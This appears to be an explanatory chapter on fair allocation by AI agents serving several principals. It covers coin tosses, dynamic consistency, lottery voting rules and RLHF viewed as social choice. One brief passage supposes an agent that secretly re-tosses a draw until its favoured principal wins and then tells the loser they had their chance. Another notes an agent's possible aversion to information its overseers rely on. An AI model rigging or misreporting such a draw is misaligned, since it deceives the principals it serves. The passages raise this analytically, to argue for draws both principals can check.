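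Joint failure often makes each loss worse, and the principals' own utilities should include this effect. If a principal whose files are gone can recover most of them from the other's copy, a single failure might lower that principal's utility by 0.3 instead of 1. Separate agents then give each principal an expected utility of about 0.997, and both orders of aggregation favour separate agents. A designer who has counted all such effects and still wants to avoid a common disaster can express that preference only through an ex post score whose W treats the second loss as worse than the first.

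## What the agent should do after the coin has landed

An agent that scores ex ante has a reason to toss a coin for the computing hour (F), but once the coin lands, the same welfare function can give it a reason to ignore the result.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrated the problem with a mother who has two children and one indivisible treat. As Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell it in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, the mother would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. She tosses, and Abby wins. Ben then says she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat. The mother refuses, telling Ben that he had his chance.

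Under the ex ante formula, Ben is right. Mom has the same options after the toss as before it, so a score that depends only on those options must rank them in the same order.

### Why the agent changes its mind

Suppose the agent uses the minimum and the outside cluster (J) is not on offer. Before the toss, the coin toss (F) scores 0.5 and the shortened runs (S) score 0.4, so the agent tosses. The coin lands in favor of principal 1. Giving principal 1 the hour (A) now scores 0, while S still scores 0.4 and another toss scores 0.5. So the agent tosses again, and keeps tossing until the deadline leaves no time for another toss. It then runs the two shortened jobs. Each principal gets 0.4, although each could have expected 0.5 if the agent had acted on the first toss.

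Ben's request would also spoil the first toss. If Mom tosses again only when Ben loses, he gets the treat three times in four.

Some of Epstein and Segal's quadratic functions rank A above the shortened runs, so ex ante agents that use them would at least let somebody have the full run. But all of those functions rank a toss above A, so these agents would still rather toss again.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind such reversals. *Consequentialism* here means only that a choice depends on what can still happen, and *reduction* means that the agent values a plan exactly as it values the lottery the plan produces. Reduction leads the agent to plan to toss the coin and obey it, because that lottery scores 0.5. Consequentialism leads it to disregard tails once the coin has come up heads, and it then prefers S to A. It would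 have made the equivalent switch on tails. The agent therefore lacks *dynamic consistency*, because after the toss it no longer wants to carry out its original plan.

The economist Peter Hammond proved that this is a general problem. As Gul and Lantto (1990) explain in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, an agent that is consequentialist and always follows one stable ranking of overall lotteries must maximise expected utility, under mild conditions. A consequentialist makes the same choice between two options whether it faces them immediately or after a chance event that could have led elsewhere. If its plans also agree with its choices, mixing both options with the same third one can't change which it prefers, and that is the independence axiom. An agent that strictly prefers the coin breaks independence, so under those mild conditions it must also give up either consequentialism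 or always following one stable ranking.

### A sequence that leaves everyone expecting less

The main attraction of ex ante prioritarianism, which adds up a function such as the square root of each person's expected utility, is that it respects ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that it loses this attraction when choices follow a chance event. A fair coin lands first, and the agent then chooses whether to go up or down:

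| Coin | Up (Alice, Bob) | Down (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 1) | (1 + δ + ε, 1 − δ) |
| Tails | (1, 1) | (1 − δ, 1 + δ + ε) |

Going down takes δ from one person and gives the other δ + ε. Suppose δ is 0.36, ε is 0.04, and the agent scores each outcome by adding the square roots of what the two people have. Going up leaves each person with 1 and scores 1 + 1 = 2. Going down leaves one with 1.40 and the other with 0.64, and scores about 1.18 + 0.80 = 1.98. The agent therefore goes up whichever way the coin lands, and each person expects 1. If it went down in both cases, each would expect the average of 1.40 and 0.64, which is 1.02.

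The argument works for any strictly concave function, not only the square root. Starting from 1, losing δ lowers the function's value by more than gaining δ raises it, and also by more than gaining δ + ε raises it if ε is small enough. The agent then always goes up, although going down both times would raise everyone's expectation by ε/2. Always going up therefore violates what Gustafsson calls the Weak Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto Principle, which rules out a plan if everybody expects more from another feasible plan.

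Each choice in the example is between outcomes that are certain, so the proof covers any form of prioritarianism that treats a remaining choice as if it were the whole problem. This includes ex post prioritarianism, so an ex post agent would also go up. But before the toss, the ex post agent would have approved of going up, while the ex ante agent would have planned to go down. The computing case has the same structure, with the shortened runs as "up" and the winner's full run as "down".

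Someone might object that going down both times was never feasible, since the agent could predict that it would go up. Gustafsson replies that the agent goes up only because it follows the theory being assessed, and the fact that a theory's followers will obey it doesn't excuse a bad result. He concludes that the usual argument for preferring ex ante to ex post prioritarianism fails, because both can leave everyone with a lower expectation.

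### Keeping to the plan

A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers a different one. In Gustafsson's case it goes down both times and each person expects 1.02. In the computing case it gives the hour to whoever won the toss.

After heads, the resolute agent takes 0.36 from Bob to give Alice 0.40, knowing that Bob will be worse off than Alice. Gustafsson objects that this conflicts with the idea behind prioritarianism. He also thinks it strange to let an expectation calculated in ignorance decide the matter once the facts are known. The case against the resolute agent is weaker when the people involved agreed to the draw. Two researchers who asked for a coin toss have a reason to want the agent to honour the result, but Alice and Bob in Gustafsson's example made no such agreement.

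He also objects that the starting point is arbitrary. Suppose each agent plans from the first choice it faces, and one agent handles heads while another handles tails. Both begin after the coin has landed, so both go up, and Alice and Bob again expect 1 instead of 1.02. To avoid this, all agents could plan from the beginning of time. But some people might never have existed, so it is doubtful that they had an expected level of well-being at that point.

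An AI system that hands its work to a new instance after a draw is in the same position as those two agents. Its principals can agree that the plan starts when they began sharing the agent, so its designer doesn't need to go back to the beginning of time. The agent can then pass the plan on to its successors.

The agent could also make it impossible to deviate, for instance by having the scheduler run the coin toss and start the winning job without consulting the agent again. Gustafsson points out that this requires an option to bind oneself, which his example lacks. Software often has such an option. But then the agent can't respond to new information, such as principal 1 cancelling the job, unless its plan provides for that. To allow for events it didn't foresee, the agent could ask whether it would have planned differently had it thought of them beforehand. By that test, a cancelled job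 is a reason to change course, but the coin coming up heads isn't, because the plan already covered it.

### Counting the chance that Ben had

Machina's own solution is to change what Mom cares about after the toss. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he argues that a risk someone has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. The chance Ben had therefore still counts after he has lost.

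For the computing agent, this means judging each option after heads together with what it would have done after tails, which was to give principal 2 the hour:

| Choice after heads | Expected utilities over both results | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Give principal 1 the hour | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Toss again | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 |
| Run both shortened jobs | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.2 |

The agent now prefers to honour the toss. It behaves just like the resolute agent, but it doesn't have to act against its present preferences.

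Gul and Lantto accept that this answers Hammond's argument, and then propose a weaker condition. An agent should still be willing to choose the lottery it liked best at the start if that lottery is still available and the agent has gained no new options. It can't be disappointed, because it has lost nothing that it wanted. This is very nearly Ben's argument. For agents that meet the mild conditions above, Gul and Lantto prove that the condition is equivalent to *betweenness*, which requires an agent that ranks two options equally to rank any mixture of them equally with both. Anyone who follows Diamond breaks betweenness. Gul and Lantto mention Mom in a footnote and suggest that cases of fairness with an indivisible prize are "perhaps of less relevance for a theory of rational behavior under uncertainty", but these cases are highly relevant to an agent whose job is to allocate an indivisible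 hour.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend Mom by appealing to the value of chances. If having had a chance is itself good for Ben, then tossing a coin isn't equivalent to a bare lottery over who eats the treat, and the options after the toss aren't equivalent to the same options before it. Mom can then violate both reduction and consequentialism without being irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related argument that when individuals value uncertain prospects in their own right, their behaviour in sequences of choices can't show that they are irrational.

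The agent's judgement depends on a result that didn't happen, so in practice principal 2 has to trust that the agent would have obeyed tails. An agent that secretly favoured principal 1 could keep tossing in private until heads came up, and then tell principal 2 that they had their chance. Principal 2 has good evidence of having had a chance only if both principals can check the draw and the agent has to announce beforehand that it will follow the result.

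### Planning around the change of mind

A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It foresees that a toss will end in the shortened runs, so it chooses those straight away. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, traces this approach to the economist Robert Strotz and says economists usually interpret it as a game between one person's successive selves. The approach restores consistency, but each principal gets 0.4 when 0.5 was possible.

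It also means the agent can gain by giving up options. Suppose there is time for only one toss. If someone else books the slow machine before the coin lands, the agent can no longer fall back on the shortened runs, so it can toss the coin, which gives each principal an expected 0.5.

Having to look at the coin also lowers what each principal can expect. Each again expects 0.5 if the agent can tell the scheduler, without looking, to run whichever job the coin selects, but only 0.4 if it has to look first. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that a strict preference for randomising can produce an aversion to information. That aversion is awkward in an agent whose overseers rely on it to find and report information.

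Ex post scoring avoids all these problems. The agent scores each outcome separately, so the probability of reaching an outcome doesn't affect how it ranks the options there. If it scores outcomes by the minimum, it prefers the shortened runs to A both before and after a toss. The drawbacks, which Adler and Sanchirico accept, are that each principal expects 0.4 and the coin has no advantage over an outright gift.

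An agent that adds up utilities is also consistent, and it doesn't give up the extra 0.1. After heads, A scores 1 and the shortened runs score 0.8, so the agent gives someone the hour. It is indifferent between obeying the coin, tossing again and giving the hour to principal 2, so its welfare function gives it no reason to obey the draw. But because it is indifferent, its designer can, without lowering total utility, add a rule that it must obey any draw it has announced.

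### What people do when they can choose again

In experiments with 702 subjects, Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like Mom. Each task involved dividing 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, one of which would receive a $10 donation. The computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the subject assigned the other ten. If the computer had given all ten of its tickets to family A, for example, the subject could even out the odds by giving the other ten to family B.

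In the main versions, subjects then learned whether the winning ticket was one of the computer's or one of theirs. If it was one of theirs, all of the computer's tickets had lost, and subjects got an unexpected chance to reassign their own before finding out which had won. Keeping the original allocation amounted to Mom's reply. Splitting the ten remaining tickets evenly gave family A a second chance, as Ben wanted. A subject who always did this would raise family A's chance of winning, calculated before the draw, from 50 to 75 per cent.

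In 44.3 per cent of 478 pairs of decisions, subjects sided with Ben, first evening out the overall odds and then switching to an even split of the live tickets. They evened out the overall odds and stayed with that in only 17.2 per cent. Nobody could equalise the final outcome, since only one family could get the money. Experience with both kinds of decision made little difference. Subjects were not just choosing at random between options they liked equally. In a separate test of the initial allocations, they refused 47 per cent of the time to move all their tickets to the less favoured family, even when doing so would have added $5 to the prize.

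One possible explanation is that people, like the agent that uses the minimum, abandon a plan they would have liked to keep. Another is that they follow a simple rule of evening out whatever chances they currently control. Andreoni and colleagues used two tests to tell these explanations apart.

In the first, 46 subjects wrote instructions before the draw for what to do if one of their own tickets won. Someone who cared about the overall odds would have repeated the original allocation, because it already covered that case. Instead, 57 per cent of the instructions split the tickets evenly, and only 16 per cent kept the overall odds even.

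In the other test, 72 subjects could give up the opportunity to revise. They chose to commit 40.6 per cent of the time and to stay flexible 30.2 per cent of the time, and said they didn't care the rest of the time. The preference for commitment is weak evidence that many of them feared changing their minds, because the subjects who had switched to an even split at both earlier opportunities asked for commitment only 17 per cent of the time and for flexibility more than half of the time. Those who had never revised asked for commitment more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid answering the same question twice. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the simple rule is the most common attitude, though some people do seem to want protection from their own later choices.

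These results describe how undergraduates divide a small donation between strangers, and Andreoni and colleagues don't claim to derive a standard for ethical choice. The results also leave open whether subjects kept to the rule after thinking it through or missed its consequences. No subject commented on the tension between their two decisions, and several explained the second with phrases such as "Same as before". If subjects didn't notice that a revision gives one family a 75 per cent chance, they didn't endorse that result. They also had no stake of their own and had promised the families nothing, unlike an agent that has told two principals it will toss a coin.

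The findings matter more directly for developers who train agents on human approval. If raters resemble these subjects, they will approve of a fair draw when they judge the whole plan, but of a second draw when they judge the agent's next step. An agent trained on both kinds of rating would probably learn to plan a fair draw and then break the plan by drawing again.

### Agents that re-plan

Whether an AI agent has this problem depends partly on when its software applies the welfare function. Suppose a developer searches once for the policy with the best ex ante minimum. The search finds "toss the coin, then run the winner's job", and a program that executes this policy gives each principal an expected 0.5. If the developer then adds a planner that searches again at every step using the same function, the agent will abandon the winner's job and each principal will get 0.4. Tests of the original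 policy wouldn't reveal the change.

A plain sum removes this conflict for coin tosses, but not when the objectives discount the future at different rates. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

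| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But an agent that re-plans tomorrow with the same weights faces the same table and puts off work again. It never starts, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this in general. Suppose that the agent and each objective maximise expected utility and are dynamically consistent. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent whenever all its objectives are, that every objective has some influence, and that the method must work whatever the objectives' discount rates. Then the agent's reward can't be *Markovian*, meaning that it can't depend only on the current state and action. Take two plans that are equal in value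 under objective 1 but not under objective 2. Only objective 2 can determine which plan the agent prefers, so the agent has to discount delays at objective 2's rate. With the roles reversed, it has to use objective 1's rate, and it can't do both if the rates differ.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. At each step the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, much as Critch and Russell's agent shifts its weights after each observation because of disagreement about the odds. After one day of play, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

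With this kind of consistency, the agent follows the first day's priorities forever, which Pitis considers a strong case against relying on it over long periods. He proposes *historical discounting*, in which the influence of earlier priorities gradually fades. In one example, the person's tastes shift over ten days towards playing only occasionally. If the first day's priorities never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. If the agent follows only the current day's priorities, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. With a slow fade, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The slow fade loses little by the first day's standards because they give little weight to the distant future. No such compromise is possible when a coin toss decides a single hour,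 because the agent must either honour the draw or not.

### Remembering who got what

An agent that wants to be fair over many nights must also remember what each principal has received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) studies how much it should remember. If the agent adds up everything each principal has ever received, the totals grow without limit. Kumar and Yeoh instead multiply the old total by a factor γ below 1 before adding the latest utility. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the limit is 10 and an allocation loses half its influence after about seven steps. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 and the same loss takes about 69 steps.

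In one experiment, programs were trained to hand out two items at each step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently benefited more than the rest. The welfare function was either the minimum or the product of the recipients' benefits, and episodes ran from 100 to 10,000 steps. Programs without memory produced high inequality at every length. Programs with full totals did well up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 they were no fairer than those without memory. Programs with discounted totals kept learning at all lengths, and a discount factor γ of 0.99 worked well for both welfare functions.

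This shows that raw totals are hard to learn from, but not that an agent has to forget. If the agent aggregates by taking the minimum, only the gaps between recipients matter, and those stay small as long as it allocates fairly, so a program could store only the gaps without losing anything relevant. There may still be moral reasons for forgetting. If Alice used the agent alone for ten nights before Bob joined, an agent that remembered full totals would serve only Bob until he caught up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice.

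Their programs record what people received, whereas Machina's Mom remembers what chances they had. If principal 1 won the first night's toss, an agent that records results has a tally of 1 to 0 and gives principal 2 the hour on the second night. An agent that records chances has 0.5 for each and tosses again, so over ten nights there is about one chance in 500 that the same principal loses every time. Recording results works better for principals who keep coming back, because they end up with nearly equal shares. For a single hour, however, a record of results gives no reason to honour the toss, because it leaves out the chance that the loser had.

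Either record must last as long as the agent relies on it. If a restart wipes the agent's memory between the toss and the job, the agent will find two requests and one free hour, and toss again. Saving the result in a log that both principals can read would prevent this, though some shutdown designs call for training agents without memory of earlier draws.

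## Voting rules that choose by lottery

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its principals' utilities. In practice it has to ask, and a principal may gain by lying. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, uses lotteries partly because they can remove this incentive. Lotteries also give people with equal claims an equal chance.

A vote can end in a tie even when everyone votes honestly. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of voting rules that use chance, begins with two people who disagree about which of two options is better. Any rule that picks one option for certain has to favour either a person or an option. Most familiar voting rules have the same problem when there is a tie, and they break it by drawing lots.

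Lying by voters is harder to deal with. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible results either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ballot.

### Gibbard's theorem

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked whether voting rules that use chance can avoid manipulation. In his model, each voter ranks the options without ties, and a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever raise their own expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking. This test is demanding because a rule fails if lying would help a voter with even one improbable set of utilities.

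Gibbard gives two simple rules that leave voters no reason to falsify their ballots, though he considers both unattractive. The first, *random dictatorship*, draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so a voter does best to put their true favorite first. The second rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Ranking those two falsely can only help the one the voter likes less.

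Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or can only choose between two fixed options. An important step is to show that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot, a strategy-proof rule can change only the probabilities of those two options, and can't make the option that moved up less likely. Otherwise, a voter with certain utilities would gain by casting a false ballot.

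Under an added unanimity condition, an option has no chance of winning if everybody ranks some other option above it. This excludes rules limited to two options, because everybody might prefer a third. It also requires a rule that depends on only one voter's ballot to choose that voter's favourite. The condition forces this choice when all the voters share the same ranking, and the rule must make the same choice when the others disagree, because it ignores their ballots. This leaves only random dictatorship, in which each voter's chance of being drawn is fixed in advance.

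The theorem needs at least three options and a rule that works for every possible combination of strict rankings.

### Efficient draws from an inefficient lottery

Suppose an upgrade to the slow machine in the computing case raises the value of running shortened versions of both jobs (option C) from 0.4 to 0.6 for each principal. Principal 1 ranks A first, C second and B last, and principal 2 has the opposite ranking. Random dictatorship never picks C, because neither principal ranks it first. Each principal's expected value from the draw is 0.5, although C would give them both 0.6 for certain.

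A lottery is *ex post efficient* if, for every outcome it can produce, no other outcome is better for everyone. It is *ex ante efficient* if no other lottery gives everyone a higher expected utility. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient here, since replacing either A or B would hurt whoever has the hour, but it isn't ex ante efficient. ("Ex post" here has the stricter sense used in fair division.)

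An agent that sees only rankings can't fix this, because the rankings would be the same if C were worth 0.4. Giving C any probability would then be inefficient, since both principals would expect more from a coin toss between A and B than from C. When C is worth 0.6, giving both A and B some probability is inefficient, since shifting equal amounts from each to C helps both principals. Only choosing A for certain or B for certain is efficient in both cases. Gibbard proves more generally that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that guarantees ex ante efficiency must make the same voter dictator every time.

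Asking the principals for utilities gives them a new way to cheat. Suppose the agent chooses the lottery with the highest product of expected utilities. If both principals are honest, it picks C. But if principal 1 claims C is worth only 0.45, the agent adds a 1-in-11 chance of A to compensate, and principal 1's true expected utility rises from 0.6 to about 0.64. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that Gibbard's random dictatorship result still holds when voters report utilities.

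Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to the two researchers, because the agent already knows that each of them wants the hour, so its rule doesn't have to handle a principal 1 who would rather have principal 2's job run. The agent can ask each whether they prefer C to a coin toss, choose C if both say yes, and otherwise toss the coin. Neither can gain by lying. However, this rule can miss a lottery that both would prefer. If C is worth 0.4 to principal 1 and 0.9 to principal 2, principal 1 will reject C, and each will expect 0.5 from the coin toss. A one-in-five chance of A, with C otherwise, would give them 0.52 and 0.72.

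Other restrictions on preferences also allow more strategy-proof rules. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers an odd number of voters whose rankings always produce such a winner. The strategy-proof rules that don't exclude any option in advance are then mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that picks the Condorcet winner. If more combinations of rankings are allowed, and the larger set is sufficiently connected, the only such rules are random dictatorships.

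### Sharing out several goods

In Gibbard's setting, voters can't report ties, but ties are unavoidable when people share out private goods, because each person is indifferent between all outcomes that give them the same thing. The usual way to extend random dictatorship to allow ties is to draw the voters in random order and let each in turn narrow the remaining options to their favourites.

Suppose four researchers want two machines, East and West, each with room for one job. Ann and Ben prefer East, Cara and Dan prefer West, and all of them prefer either machine to none. If they choose in random order, each has a 5-in-12 chance of their preferred machine and a 1-in-12 chance of the other. Someone gets the other machine when, for example, Ann goes first and Ben second, so Ben has to settle for West. That outcome is still efficient, because nobody could do better without leaving Ann or Ben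 worse off. But tossing one coin between Ann and Ben for East, and another between Cara and Dan for West, would make all four better off, whatever their exact utilities, because each would have a 6-in-12 chance of their preferred machine.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin drew attention to this gap between ex post and ex ante efficiency in 2001. Here the waste can be seen from the rankings alone, whereas in option C one also has to know the utilities. Their remedy treats each good as a cake made of probability. Everyone eats at the same speed from their favourite unfinished cake, so Ann and Ben each eat half of East. This removes all the waste that can be seen from the rankings, but some people can now raise their expected utility by reporting a false ranking.

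Later results suggest that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that once voters can report ties, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness. Brandt's survey reports a broader theorem for at least four voters and four options. If a rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, it must sometimes either choose a lottery that is inefficient for all utilities that fit the rankings, or reward a voter for lying, whatever that voter's utilities. The proof was so long that researchers found it with a computer and checked it in a proof assistant.

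These guarantees don't limit how unequal a single draw can be. Researchers working on "best of both worlds" fairness look for lotteries that are fair in advance and nearly fair in every draw. Suppose two principals share three identical hours. Tossing one coin for all three hours gives each principal an expected 1.5 hours but leaves one with nothing. Giving each principal one hour and tossing a coin for the third hour has the same expectation, but the loser ends up only one hour behind.

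Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish proved in 2020 that such a lottery always exists when people value a bundle by adding up the values of its goods. Under it, nobody prefers another person's prospects before the draw, and anyone who envies another person's bundle afterward would no longer envy it if one good were removed. They also showed that these two guarantees can't always be combined with economic efficiency. When the only good is one indivisible hour, every outcome meets the second guarantee, because removing the hour leaves nothing to envy. The same problem arises for a chatbot that can send only one reply on a disputed question.

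### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship looks only at each voter's favourite. *Maximal lotteries* look only at how many voters prefer each option to each other option. Germain Kreweras proposed them in the 1960s for cases in which majorities go round in a circle. In one of Brandt's examples, five voters rank three options:

- Two voters rank X first, Y second and Z third.
- Two rank Y first, Z second and X third.
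- One ranks Z first, X second and Y third.

X beats Y by 3 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 4 to 1, and Z beats X by 3 to 2, so whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

The maximal lottery can be found through a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and whoever names the more popular one wins its margin of victory from the other. X wins 1 against Y, Y wins 3 against Z, and Z wins 1 against X. A predictable player will lose, so each should randomise with probabilities that leave the opponent no advantageous choice. If the opponent names X, then Z wins 1 and Y loses 1, so Y and Z need equal probabilities. If the opponent names Y, then X wins 1 and Z loses 3, so X needs three times the probability of Z. The maximal lottery is therefore 60 per cent for X and 20 per cent each for Y and Z. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every such game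 has a solution.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always chooses it. A player who always names that option never loses, and an opponent who sometimes names another option loses to that player on average. Brandt cites strong evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries might rarely need to randomise in practice.

Brandt and two co-authors proved in 2016 that, when voters have strict rankings, only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency conditions among rules that treat voters alike and meet some mild technical conditions. The first condition is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. The second applies when one option comes in several near-identical versions. The number of versions must not affect the other options' chances, and the versions must divide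 that option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. No rule without chance satisfies both conditions. The second is especially relevant to language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

A maximal lottery does not protect minorities. If two people prefer X and one prefers Y, it always picks X, and on average a person gets their preferred option with probability two-thirds. Random dictatorship lowers that average to five-ninths but gives the third person a chance of getting Y. Maximal lotteries are also open to manipulation. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's results, no strategy-proof rule can always elect the Condorcet winner. When two principals have opposite rankings, the rule does not narrow the choice at all, because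 every head-to-head vote is a 1–1 tie and so every lottery is maximal.

The central guarantee is that no other lottery would beat the chosen one in a majority vote on average. The option drawn can still be unpopular. If the five voters draw X, for example, three of them would have preferred Z. But voters never unanimously prefer another option to the one drawn.

### Training on raters who disagree

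Halpern and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training language models on human preferences, behaves like a voting rule called the *Borda rule*. This rule ranks each answer by how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The match is exact if the reward model can score each answer freely and has unlimited data. Training then shifts the language model towards the answers with the highest scores.

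*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with an example. Two people in five rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red collects 7 pairwise votes to blue's 6 because everyone prefers red to green.

They simulated 2,048 comparisons by such a population and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. The copy trained with RLHF almost always answered red. When they removed green from the options, the same method produced a model that answered blue. A copy trained by self-play, in which the model's answers compete for the raters' approval, answered blue in both cases. With three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while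 the RLHF model settled on green.

The self-play method is a form of Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in pairwise comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is a maximal lottery. Their tests used simulated raters and one-word answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how much it matters for ordinary conversations. In the case of the cycle, someone who asks the self-play model once still gets a single colour, and two-thirds of the population would prefer another specific colour.

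Neither method represents minorities in proportion to their numbers. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, both train the model to give the first answer every time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose two further conditions. The first is that the probability of each answer should be at least some fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. The second limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by lying. Random dictatorship meets both perfectly, since it gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. It also meets two standard conditions, that an answer all raters prefer to another should be favoured over it and that rising in the rankings shouldn't make an answer less likely.

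But a developer can't learn random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone. The two principals who rank A, C, B and B, C, A split evenly on every pair. So would two principals who rank C, A, B and B, A, C. Both cases produce the same comparison data, but random dictatorship never picks C in the first case and picks it half the time in the second. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask raters for their favourites or keep track of who made each comparison.

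Kim and colleagues work with what the data do reveal. If 70 per cent of raters prefer some other answer to Y, at most 30 per cent can have Y as their favourite. Their rule finds this upper limit for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to it. Applied to the two populations above, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Red, green and blue | Cycle of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
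| Borda | Red | Y |
| Maximal lottery | Blue | X 60%, Y 20%, Z 20% |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60%, red 40% | X 40%, Y 40%, Z 20% |
| Proportional to upper limits | Blue 60%, red 40% | X 40%, Y 40%, Z 20% |

The rule doesn't always match random dictatorship. For the two principals with option C, every upper limit is 50 per cent, so the rule gives each option a one-third chance. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

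Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They measured how often raters preferred the policy's choice to a random film, and how close the worst-represented group came to its proportional share. RLHF won 78 per cent of comparisons and Nash learning 77 per cent, but each gave at least one group none of its share. The new rule won 60 per cent and gave every group at least 49 per cent of its share. Adjusting a setting moves the rule gradually towards the majority's choice. No setting can fully satisfy both the majority and proportional representation, because always choosing a Condorcet winner means never choosing a minority's favourite.

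Tests on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were less clear. With 1,000 simulated raters and ten colours, the new rule gave the worst-represented group only 9 per cent of its share, though direct preference optimisation, a common training method, gave it nothing. In two tests with more realistic prompts, where another model judged which group each response suited, the new rule scored 14 per cent against 13 on one and 50 per cent against 38 on the other.

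Proportional shares can also leave many individual users with an answer they didn't want. If 60 per cent of users favour blue and the model answers blue 60 per cent of the time, its answers reflect the population's preferences, but on average 48 per cent of users get the colour they didn't want. When an answer affects only the person who asked, the model could follow that person's preference. The case for a lottery is stronger when one decision applies to everyone.

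### One model in place of a random dictator

A literal random dictatorship for language models would mean training a separate model for each rater and then picking one at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed model can have the same average effect.

One analysis describes each response by a list of features and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Given a pair of responses, the model chooses one with probabilities that depend on its own weights. The model's *impact* is how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's expected welfare depends only on this impact.

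Each person has an ideal impact, and random dictatorship delivers the average of these ideals. By the theorem, one setting of the model's weights delivers exactly that average, unless the average lies on the boundary of what any model can achieve, in which case a series of models can come as close as desired. The single model achieves the average through its own randomness, which doesn't have to match the raters' split on each query as long as the overall totals are the same.

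Three procedures therefore have the same expected impact: drawing one person and using their ideal model for every query, drawing a new person for each query, and using the single model. They get the same ex ante scores, but their results may look very different. If the developer draws once, one person's views govern every answer until the next draw. Drawing a new person for each query, or using the single model, spreads the wins and losses, so over thousands of queries each person's welfare will probably end up near its expected value. None of the three protects a user on a particular query. The single model also has to keep its randomness, because if the developer sets it to always return the likelier response, the majority in a 60–40 split always wins.

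The assumption about utilities narrows the domain of Gibbard's theorem, so other rules, such as a majority vote on each query, are also strategy-proof. A majority vote ignores the strength of preferences, so exaggerating them has no effect. Since utilities add up across queries, nobody gains by giving up one vote to influence another.

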